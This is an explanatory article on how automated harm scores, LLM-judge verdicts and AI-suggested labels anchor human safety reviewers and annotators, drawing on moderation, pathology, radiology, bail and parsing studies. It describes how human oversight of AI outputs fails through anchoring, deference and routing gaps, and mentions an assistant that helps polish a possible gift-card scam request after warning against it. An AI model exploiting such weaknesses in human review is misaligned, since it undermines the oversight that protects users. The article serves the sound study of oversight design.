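# How automated scores shown in review interfaces anchor human safety reviewers

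## Review interfaces, automated scores and anchoring

A safety reviewer reads content or the output of an AI system and decides whether it breaks a rule or could do harm. Social media platforms employ reviewers to moderate posts, and AI companies employ them to check chatbot conversations and grade the results of safety tests. People can't read all of this material, so automated systems go through it first, and their results often stay on the screen while the reviewer decides. A score shown this way can act as an anchor, which means the reviewer's decision ends up closer to the score than it would have been based on the material alone. Few experiments have looked for this effect in people who review AI outputs for safety. Most of the evidence comes from content moderation, data annotation and medicine.

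### One conversation, from score to label

In one example from OpenAI's alignment blog, a user wanted help rewording a message that asked another person for a gift card. The assistant warned against asking for money but then polished the request anyway. An automated check flagged the exchange, noting in its written reasons that gift-card requests in an intimate setting are a common pattern in romance scams. Someone short of money might also send such a request to a partner, so a person has to read the conversation.

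Suppose this conversation now passes through a typical review tool (the scores here are invented). A model first rates it, returning 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may be a classifier, which has learned from labeled examples to sort items into categories, or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels the outputs of an AI system. Some systems return more than a number. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, the priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, what led to the assessment.

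The system then applies a threshold to the score. If the team has set the cutoff at 0.7, a score of 0.83 becomes the verdict "unsafe", which the interface might show on an orange badge, with red starting at 0.9. The verdict is the label that the automated system displays, and it is less precise than the score because 0.71 and 0.89 produce the same badge. With a cutoff of 0.85, the conversation that scored 0.83 would be labeled "safe".

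The conversation then enters a queue, where a person eventually opens it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff judge flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The staff then decide whether to treat it as a violation, escalate it or dismiss it. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, a documentation page for the company's cloud AI service, describes the job slightly differently, saying that authorized employees "confirm or correct" the classification. A reviewer with that instruction starts from the machine's answer and decides whether it is right. In *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a column for interface designers, Yocco (2026) argues that checking an answer is a different mental task from producing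 one, and that it keeps people's judgments closer to the suggestion.

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe such a screen in detail, though it is used to review AI-made video ads for online shops, not for safety review. When an automated judge finds a fault, the screen tags the matching question "Auto-flagged" and shows the finding, signed "Agent". A thumbs-up copies the finding into the reviewer's own answer, and a thumbs-down records a rejection. The reviewer must give every finding one or the other before submitting the ad.

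Tools differ in which cues they display. For the gift-card conversation a reviewer might see any of these:

| Cue | What might appear on the screen |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Unsafe" or "likely scam" |
| Number | A harm score of 0.83 |
| Color | An orange or red badge |
| Confidence | "92% sure", beside the verdict |
| Explanation | A sentence on gift cards and romance scams |
| Highlighted text | A yellow band over the words that ask for the card |
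| Place in the queue | Third of 400 items, most urgent first |

Reviewers can easily confuse the severity score with the confidence figure. A system can be very sure that a conversation is mildly harmful, or quite unsure whether it is extremely harmful. Reviewers who know that the tool flags problems may also take a missing flag as a sign that there are none.

### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in groups that got 10 and 45% in groups that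 got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring is the tendency of a value seen first to pull later judgments toward it. It is one of the best-established effects in psychology, although researchers still lack a complete account of why it happens, according to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018).

People can also generate their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. For students who saw the same product written from 1 upward, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated too little. Similarly, a reviewer who never sees a score can still anchor on a first impression of the conversation. Hiding the score removes only the anchor that makes the reviewer's errors correlate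 with the machine's.

A safety score differs from a number on a wheel in an important way, which is that it usually carries information. Moving toward it can be sensible. Researchers who study advice-taking measure the movement with a ratio called the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out in a study of pathologists:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

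Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. If a reviewer would have rated the gift-card conversation 40 out of 100 for severity but answers 60 after seeing a machine rating of 80, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it. When advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational, but people give advice a weight of only about 0.3 on average. The ratio measures how far someone moved, not whether they should have moved, which depends on how good the advice was.

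When a review screen shows several cues, such as an orange badge, a score of 0.83 and third place in the queue, they may all derive from a single number. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people feel great confidence when their inputs agree, even if the inputs are redundant and so add little information. A reviewer who treats the three cues as separate pieces of evidence is counting the same number three times.

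### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, task monitoring and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer who labels an innocent gift-card message a scam because a badge marks it as one makes an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the reviewer misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

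The video-ad study offers weak evidence of omission errors. On scenes that more than one reviewer had seen, 26 of the 29 product faults that the automated judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged faults. Reviewers may have stopped looking where the judge flagged nothing, or the unflagged faults may have been hard to see.

Anchoring and automation bias overlap when a reviewer sees a machine's score before deciding, and some researchers treat one as a facet of the other. But an anchor can come from any source, even one with no expertise, such as a wheel of fortune. Automation bias involves only machines, and it can occur when no number is shown.

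Rosbach and colleagues measured both in one experiment. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In the final answers the AI's figure weighed nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates, which is a measure of anchoring. For automation bias the researchers counted only the cases in which wrong advice overturned a judgment that had been correct, and found a rate of about 7%. (The AI still improved performance overall.)

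Over-reliance is following the automated verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, regardless of what the reviewer was thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them in nearly the same way, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) matches them to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms, "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Annotation research uses different terms. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied pre-annotation, in which a machine suggests labels and people review them. They call keeping a wrong suggestion "undercorrection" and changing a right one "overcorrection", so undercorrection is over-reliance.

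A reviewer can over-rely on a score without being anchored by it. Someone with 400 items left may click "confirm" on a wrong verdict without reading the conversation, to finish the queue faster. The score has not shifted their judgment of the conversation, because they never formed one. When the score is right, an anchored reviewer is not over-relying on it. Outside research, people tend not to distinguish these ideas. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) analyzes, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", all under the name automation bias.

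### Routing

A score can also affect safety review without anyone seeing it, if it is used to decide which items people review. This is called routing. The process OpenAI describes includes routing, since trained staff assess a conversation after automated systems flag it. In the invented example above, a score of 0.4 would have kept the gift-card conversation out of the queue, so no reviewer would have opened it.

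Bad routing leaves a harmful conversation unread, while anchoring leaves it read and mislabeled. No improvement to the review screen helps with the unread ones. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If self-assessment were the only path to a human reader, the remaining 22% would go unread however careful the reviewers were. (Anthropic uses it as one layer among several.)

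A tool can sort the queue by score but hide the score, or it can give people a random sample with the scores displayed. Sorting determines what people read first, but it can also influence their judgment, because a reviewer who knows that the list runs from worst to mildest knows something about the top item before opening it. Microsoft may instead use human review when automated review falls short of its confidence thresholds. Reviewers then get the items with the least certain automated classifications, which have the most potential to mislead them when displayed.

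### Testing for the effect

The simplest test for anchoring compares the labels reviewers give when the score is shown with those they give when it is hidden, separately for items where the score is right and items where it is wrong. If showing the score increases agreement with it on both kinds of item, it is influencing reviewers whether or not it is correct, but if agreement rises only where the score is right, it is helping them judge the items.

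Overall accuracy can hide the harm from anchoring. Suppose reviewers label 80% of items correctly on their own. When they can see the score, they label 90% of items correctly where the score is right, but only 50% where it is wrong. If the score is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy rises to 86%, so the tool looks like a success even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching its mistakes.

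Sorting items this way requires knowing which scores are right. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants extracted emissions figures from company reports, where one can check the number against the table. There is no similar way to check whether the gift-card request was a scam, so the reference has to be other people's judgment. If those people also saw the score, the test is circular. The remedy is to use blind labels, which people assign without seeing any automated score or verdict.

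Safety teams use human labels to measure how often a model is wrong and to catch harms it missed, so they want those labels to be independent of the model's output. A label that relies on that output tends to repeat the errors the team is looking for.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even when people answer before seeing the AI's verdict, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI if their first answer already matched the verdict.

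The video-ad study shows why it matters which items have blind labels. With the judge's findings on screen, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads with the findings hidden marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round, and that person's rate fell from 57% with the findings to 19% without them. Tiredness may explain some of the drop, since with the findings hidden this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the ads and 12% in the last third. But the drop is so large that it is hard to doubt the findings changed the labels.

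It is unclear whether the changes were improvements. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of blind-labeled scenes. That gap may overstate how much reviewers over-relied on the judge, because the ads in the study probably had more faults than those scenes, and a judge's flags are right more often when there are more faults to find. Nobody had blind-labeled the reviewed ads, so Agarwaal and colleagues could not say how many of the extra marks were real faults and how many came from trusting the judge too much.

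## Why a displayed score changes a reviewer's judgment

In the video-ad study, reviewers marked far more faults when they could see the automated judge's findings. They may have started from each finding and adjusted too little, looked for evidence to support it, agreed with it to save time, or given it weight as they would a colleague's opinion. A team that wants to reduce a score's influence needs to know which explanation applies, because extra reading time might help with one and not another. If reviewers are using the score sensibly, there may be nothing to fix, at least where the team wants a correct label and doesn't need an independent one.

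### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it, but stop too soon. Suppose a reviewer would accept any severity rating from 50 to 75 for the gift-card conversation. If the screen shows 83, the reviewer adjusts down and stops at about 75, the top of that range. If it shows 20, the reviewer adjusts up and stops near 50. Adjusting takes effort, so people should stop sooner when hurried or distracted. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a version in which people rationally stop early, giving up some accuracy to save time.

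A reviewer can also treat the score as a hypothesis. On seeing 0.83, the reviewer asks whether the conversation is really that bad and looks for signs that it is. The intimate tone and the request for a gift card come to mind easily, while the assistant's warning against asking for money gets less attention. Psychologists call this selective accessibility. The reviewer can give honest reasons for the label, but those reasons rely too heavily on evidence that supports the score. More time may not help, since the reviewer may spend it on the same passages.

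A simpler explanation is that reviewers are saving effort. A reviewer with 400 items left may adopt the displayed verdict without forming a view. This is deference, not anchoring in the strict sense, and the resulting labels match the verdict whatever the conversation contains. Deference should increase with workload and when correcting a verdict takes more work than accepting it.

Agreeing with a displayed score can save a reviewer from blame as well as work. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. A content reviewer whose supervisor audits their labels has a similar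 reason to agree with the score, even when they have plenty of time.

Lastly, a reviewer may be right to adjust their judgment toward an informative score. A good tool justifies a larger adjustment than a poor one, and a random number justifies none.

| Explanation | If reviewers know the score is random | With more time | What reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment that stops too early | It still pulls | The pull weakens | No particular pattern |
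| Selective search | It still pulls, if they consider whether it could be right | Little change | Mostly passages that fit the score |
| Saving effort | They copy it only to finish faster | They copy less | Very little |
| Sensible use of advice | No pull | Less pull only if reading makes them surer | No particular pattern |

Nothing prevents all four from operating in the same person on the same afternoon.

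### How far a score should move a reviewer

The weight of advice measures how far a score moved a reviewer, and we can calculate how far it should have moved them. Suppose a reviewer thinks a conversation has a 30% chance of breaking the rules, and an LLM judge then flags it. The judge flags 80% of real violations (its sensitivity) and 20% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). Among 1,000 conversations that look like this one to the reviewer, 300 are violations and 700 are harmless. The judge flags 240 of the violations and 140 of the harmless conversations, so 240 of its 380 flags, or 63%, are correct. The flag should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate from 30% to 63%.

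Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The flag multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which gives 1.71, or a probability of 63%. If the judge had not flagged the conversation, the odds would have been divided by 4, giving a probability of about 10%. So a reviewer who was leaning toward "safe" may be right to switch to "unsafe" after seeing the flag.

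But the calculation assumes that the judge's flags are unrelated to what the reviewer has already noticed, both among violations and among harmless conversations. This assumption is doubtful in safety review because the reviewer's estimate and the judge's flag are based on the same text. Suppose the reviewer's 30% estimate came from the words "gift card", and the judge's flags also depend mainly on those words. Among conversations that contain them, the judge might flag 95% of the scams and 80% of the innocent requests. A flag then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, so the probability should rise from 30% to 34%. A reviewer who goes to 63% has counted the same evidence twice, and only 4 points of the 33-point rise are justified.

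The judge's published figures of 80% and 20% could be accurate and still mislead this reviewer, because they are averages that include many conversations that don't mention gift cards. To use a flag properly, a reviewer would have to know how often the judge is right in conversations with the features the reviewer has already noticed, and hardly any review tool could supply that.

Radiologists seem to make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 of them to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. For radiologists who had read the same case both ways, the researchers compared the two answers using this equation:

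log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the prediction should multiply the odds, like the 4 in the example above. For an ideal Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, and the ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The version that best matched the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means they gave the AI too little weight. Its ratio was calculated as though the AI and the radiologist had looked at unrelated evidence, so the radiologists counted shared evidence twice.

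The gift-card example shows how that combination can occur. A reviewer with the radiologists' weights who starts at 30% and treats the flag as a fourfold change in the odds would end at about 40%. That is much too low if the flag is new evidence, which would make the right answer 63%, and too high if the flag mostly repeats the evidence from the gift card, which would make it 34%.

The results in the clinic-like setting of the experiment also point to double counting. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against a panel of five specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. It helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. If radiologists had merely given the AI too little weight, its predictions should have helped a little everywhere. (Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment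 in advance, but not this model of how radiologists update their beliefs.)

Bayes' rule also implies that a flag should move an unsure reviewer more than one who is almost certain. A flag that multiplies the odds by 4 takes a reviewer from 30% to 63%, but takes one who starts at 5% only to 17%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise, which produced 60,252 pairs of initial and revised beliefs. People revised their beliefs most when the verdict contradicted something they were almost certain of. They revised less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the verdict confirmed a strong belief. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was.

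One model treats the AI's verdict as a constraint on belief, and it matched these answers better than a distorted form of Bayes' rule did. A verdict of "more likely over 21" rules out beliefs below 50%, so in this model people move part of the way toward the nearest belief it allows. Someone at 5% is 45 points from that belief, someone at 30% is 20 points away, and someone at 70% has no reason to move. Without knowing how the AI reaches its verdicts, we can't say exactly what a perfect reasoner would have done, and some of the large moves may have been people correcting their own mistakes. But if safety reviewers behave this way, a flag most affects the reviewer who was nearly certain that an item was harmless, whose disagreement would have been the most informative.

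### True and altered risk scores

In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's real output. To test whether a wrong score influences judgments the way a correct one does, researchers have to alter the score. In *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement*, Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) used both real and altered scores from COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime.

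In the first experiment, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profiles, and their predictions were right 54.2% of the time. Accuracy was 51.0% for the third who also saw the true COMPAS score, and 53.5% for the third who saw the score with a warning that it might be unfair to minorities. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time, so workers who copied it would have done better on average.

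In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo used the same 40 profiles but changed the scores. One group saw each defendant's score lowered by 3 points and another saw it raised by 3, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised ones (p < 0.0001). The anchoring index, which is the gap between the two groups' answers divided by the gap between the scores they saw, averaged 57%. This is about the same as in an older experiment where people guessed the height of the tallest redwood after seeing a high or low number.

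The two experiments probably got different results because they measured different things, not because only false scores influence people. The first counted how many yes-or-no predictions came true. That number can stay the same even when scores change individual answers, if some changes correct mistakes and others introduce them. The second recorded answers on a scale, where an answer can move by a point without the person changing their mind about the defendant.

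In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked participants to estimate the probability that a person would be rearrested and to make a yes-or-no prediction. After seeing an algorithm's estimate, participants moved their own estimates substantially toward it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. The screen displayed only a probability, and the researchers think a displayed yes-or-no prediction would have had more effect on the yes-or-no answers. This suggests that in safety review, a harm score would distort severity ratings more readily than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

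An index of 57% also doesn't establish the cause. The index would be the same whether every participant moved 57% of the way toward the score or 57% of them copied it and the rest ignored it. In their comments, some participants said they ignored the scores, some relied on them heavily, some used them as a starting point, and others used them to check their own view. As far as participants knew, these were real COMPAS scores, and the advice explanation predicts that people will follow a score they have no reason to doubt. The experiment is strong evidence that a faulty score can pull human judgments toward it, which is what a team with a faulty LLM judge most needs to know, but it doesn't show why this happens.

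### Decision time and deference

If people stop adjusting because they run out of time, giving them more time should weaken the anchor. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on 47 online workers, who used ten facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice questions on which it had that accuracy. The workers then made 36 predictions with the AI's verdict on the screen. They had to spend a set time of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each. On eight of the questions, the researchers had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

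Workers rejected these altered verdicts 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The estimated effect of extra time was about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Each worker saw only two altered verdicts at each time limit.

Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by agreement with the AI. They modeled a decision as the product of the evidence, the AI's verdict and the person's prior belief, each raised to a power. For an anchored person, the power on the verdict is above 1, which makes agreement more likely. But agreement also becomes more likely when the power is 1 and the person believes that the AI is accurate, so agreement alone does not establish anchoring.

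Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes essentially this objection. Researchers could observe only whether workers disagreed with the AI. Workers with 25 seconds may have adjusted further from an anchor, or they may have deferred by default and used the extra time to find a clear reason not to, and both processes would produce the same result. Collins adds that the workers had been misled. They had good reason to believe the AI was right 85% of the time, but the verdicts they saw in the main task were right only 58% of the time. He doesn't think acting on credible information should count as a bias.

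Putting numbers on the objection makes it stronger. Consider a worker who is 70% sure that a student will pass when the AI predicts a fail. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its verdict multiplies the odds of failing by 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, and the chance of a pass drops to 29%. By this reckoning, anyone less than 85% sure of their own answer should have switched. The altered verdicts came from questions on which the AI had originally given the correct answer a probability of only 60% to 80%. A worker who read the facts as well as the AI did, and who trusted the experimenters, should therefore have accepted every one of them. (The reckoning treats the AI's verdict as fresh evidence. Since the AI used the same ten facts, a worker could reasonably have given it less weight.)

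The time effect also did not carry over to a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 479 participants and an AI that lacked three of the ten facts and was right about 60% of the time. On questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone got 61.8% right. Those who saw the AI's verdict got 36.4% right when they had 18 seconds for every question, and 37.5% when they had 25 seconds for the low-confidence questions. Accuracy reached 43.8% in a group that had the extra time and was also told when the AI's confidence was low. If early stopping were the main problem, the extra time alone should have raised accuracy more.

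Seeing the AI's verdict made people clearly less accurate when the AI was wrong, but it also made them more accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group. Collins points out that both effects follow from using the AI's advice at all, so people could have avoided the harm only by ignoring the advice completely.

Better evidence for an effect of time comes from experts. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Pathologists with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Early stopping and saving effort would both explain these findings. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when they were in a hurry.

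People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone even if they don't reject its advice too often. Collins thinks that people usually rely on AI too little, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong items. In an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test, participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so telling such people to trust the AI more, or less, would not address the main problem.

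### Experiments that could separate the explanations

If reviewers only use advice sensibly, scores that they know to be random should not affect their labels. *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports four experiments that came close to testing this. People made estimates after receiving advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. Their estimates still moved toward the advice, even after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of it. This is good evidence that part of the pull does not come from sensible use, though the experiments used estimation tasks rather than safety labels. A safety team could test its own reviewers by shuffling the scores in a practice batch, telling the reviewers that it has done so, and comparing their labels with labels made without seeing any scores.

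When reviewers record a judgment before seeing the score, the score can't have been their starting point or guided their first reading, so any later change must come from using the advice or deferring to it. If the score has more influence when people see it first, stopping early or searching selectively could explain the difference. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders and were surprised to find that people who answered first ended up closer to the algorithm's estimate, which neither explanation predicts. However, asking for a second answer may itself suggest to people that they should change their first one, and half of the assessments in that study took about 10 seconds or less.

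Researchers could also record where reviewers look, with an eye tracker or an interface that opens each part of a conversation on a click. If reviewers search selectively, those shown a high harm score would spend longer on the incriminating passages than those shown a low score on the same conversation. Reviewers who defer to the score would hardly read at all. Total reading time is easier to collect but less informative. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long with the AI's predictions as without them, which counts against saving effort as the main explanation in their case. The radiologists could still have searched selectively, spending the same few minutes mainly on the part of the lung that fit the prediction.

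## Suggested labels and pre-filled answers in annotation

Annotators label text, images or video used to train or evaluate AI systems. Many now start with labels suggested by a model, called pre-annotations, and keep or change them, much as a safety reviewer confirms or overturns a displayed verdict. Annotation is a good setting for measuring how much a displayed label influences a person's own, because researchers can give the same items to people with and without the suggestions. The annotators in these experiments worked on grammar, interviews, social media comments, company reports and video footage, but none reviewed AI outputs for safety.

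### Correcting a parser's output

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, it identifies the word that it depends on and names their relation. To measure how often a parser is right, researchers need a set of correct answers, called a gold standard. Writing one from scratch is slow, so many projects since the early 1990s have run a parser first and then had people correct its output. In one fragment, "you need help", the draft labels marked "help" as a verb, and the person checking them changed it to a noun, the object of "need".

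Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether this practice biases the gold standard. Five MIT students trained for two months and then annotated for five. The researchers randomly assigned the students' roles for each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. One student labeled the sentence from scratch, a second checked those labels, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Those checking or correcting labels did not know whether a person or a program had produced them.

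This gave three gold standards for the same sentences. For each standard, the table shows the share of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written by one person and checked by another | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

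The parsers score equally against human labels, but each scores about 4 points higher than the other when the labels started as its own output. A team choosing between them would therefore pick whichever parser had produced the initial labels. Turbo's output differed from the human labels on nearly 18% of words, but the students correcting it changed only about 11%.

Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the other parser's gold standard than on the human one. Researchers had trained both parsers on the same sentences, and the two agreed with each other on 87% of words, more than either agreed with people. When both gave the same unusual answer, a person correcting the draft could leave it in, whichever parser had produced the draft. So a team can't get a neutral gold standard by having a second, similar model suggest the labels.

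These results don't show whether the students were wrong to accept the parsers' answers. To find out, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student rank the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from. Where the human gold standard differed from Turbo's, the judges preferred the human label 62% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of label. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time where a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed. Where both parsers had proposed the label, the judges had little preference, except on which word depends on which, where they chose the human label 58% of the time.

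Most of the damage therefore came from errors that only one parser made. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels that several parsers agree on and write the rest from scratch. A safety team could do the same with several LLM judges, but it would first have to check that the verdicts the judges agree on are as good as the parsers' shared answers were.

The five students were a small group, but they had more training than most annotators get. To stop them from approving labels without looking, the review form made them delete a marker beside each word they approved. They still left many of the parsers' errors in place.

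### Labels that depend on interpretation

Safety reviewers often have to interpret what someone meant, and two careful people can disagree. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied suggested labels on this kind of task. They recruited 410 online workers (the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350) to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccines. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" as an influence on someone's health decisions, or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines.

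Five workers labeled each quote. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, in one of three formats:

- a line of text under the quote, beginning "Suggested tags"
- the same line, beginning "Suggested tags from AI"
- colored highlights on the suggested answers in the form itself

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested tags at least three of the five workers had also chosen, and repeated the calculation with stricter cutoffs.

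| Workers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions, across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Under the usual majority rule, the workers' overlap with GPT-4 roughly doubled. Highlighting the answers had the strongest effect on unanimity, raising it from 8% to 38%, but a plain line of text alone produced most of the increase in majority overlap. Workers who saw only that line had to find and tick the boxes themselves, so the increase can't come only from people leaving pre-filled answers unchanged.

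Telling workers that the tags came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them, and overlap with GPT-4 stayed within the same narrow range. (A label that names the source is much weaker than a warning that the source makes mistakes.)

Suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for the difference. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as workers who did not.

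The suggestions may have improved the labels. A worker choosing from 20 possible labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion might be a useful reminder. Agreement between workers was only low to medium even before anyone saw a suggestion, so a majority of five workers is an unreliable standard. The experiment shows that the labels moved toward GPT-4's, but not how many of the changes were corrections. Either way, the labels are a poor reference for testing GPT-4, because its suggestions influenced them.

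### How the shift raises a model's F1 score

Schroeder and colleagues measured this problem using F1, a common score for classifiers. F1 combines two figures. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that the model found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model can't get a good score by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but poor precision.

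Suppose an LLM judge flags 50 conversations as scams. Reviewers who can't see the flags label 60 conversations as scams, including 30 of the judge's 50. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, recall is 30/60, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.55. Now suppose the reviewers see the flags and accept 15 more of them. They label 75 conversations as scams, including 45 of the judge's 50. Precision rises to 0.90, recall to 0.60 and F1 to 0.72, although the judge has flagged the same conversations.

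In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 against reference labels from workers who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against those from workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its own suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons.

The increases tended to be largest for labels on which GPT-4 and the unassisted workers disagreed most. For the label about trust in community organizations, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81. This is a problem for anyone using the labels to find a model's weaknesses, because scores tend to rise most where they started lowest. A low starting score may mean that the model applies a category differently from people, and a team would want to see that difference before deciding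 whose reading is better.

The two models also agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted workers. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 with GPT-4's labels as the reference. Like the two parsers, the models seem to share tendencies that people don't have, so agreement between models is weak evidence that people would label something the same way.

Suggestions can also distort how common a category appears. Without them, workers found 4 quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, making this motive the rarest of the three personal ones. With GPT-4's text suggestions, they found 19, and the motive tied for second. A safety team that counted types of harm from labels like these could conclude that a category had become much more common when only the annotation tool had changed.

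### Experts and repeat annotators

Schroeder and colleagues note that online workers may be especially open to influence, and that people who know the subject might resist suggestions better. An earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), offers some evidence against this. Four experts in international policy analyzed transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one without help and one with GPT-4's assignments on the screen. Two experts labeled each transcript, one with the suggestions and one without.

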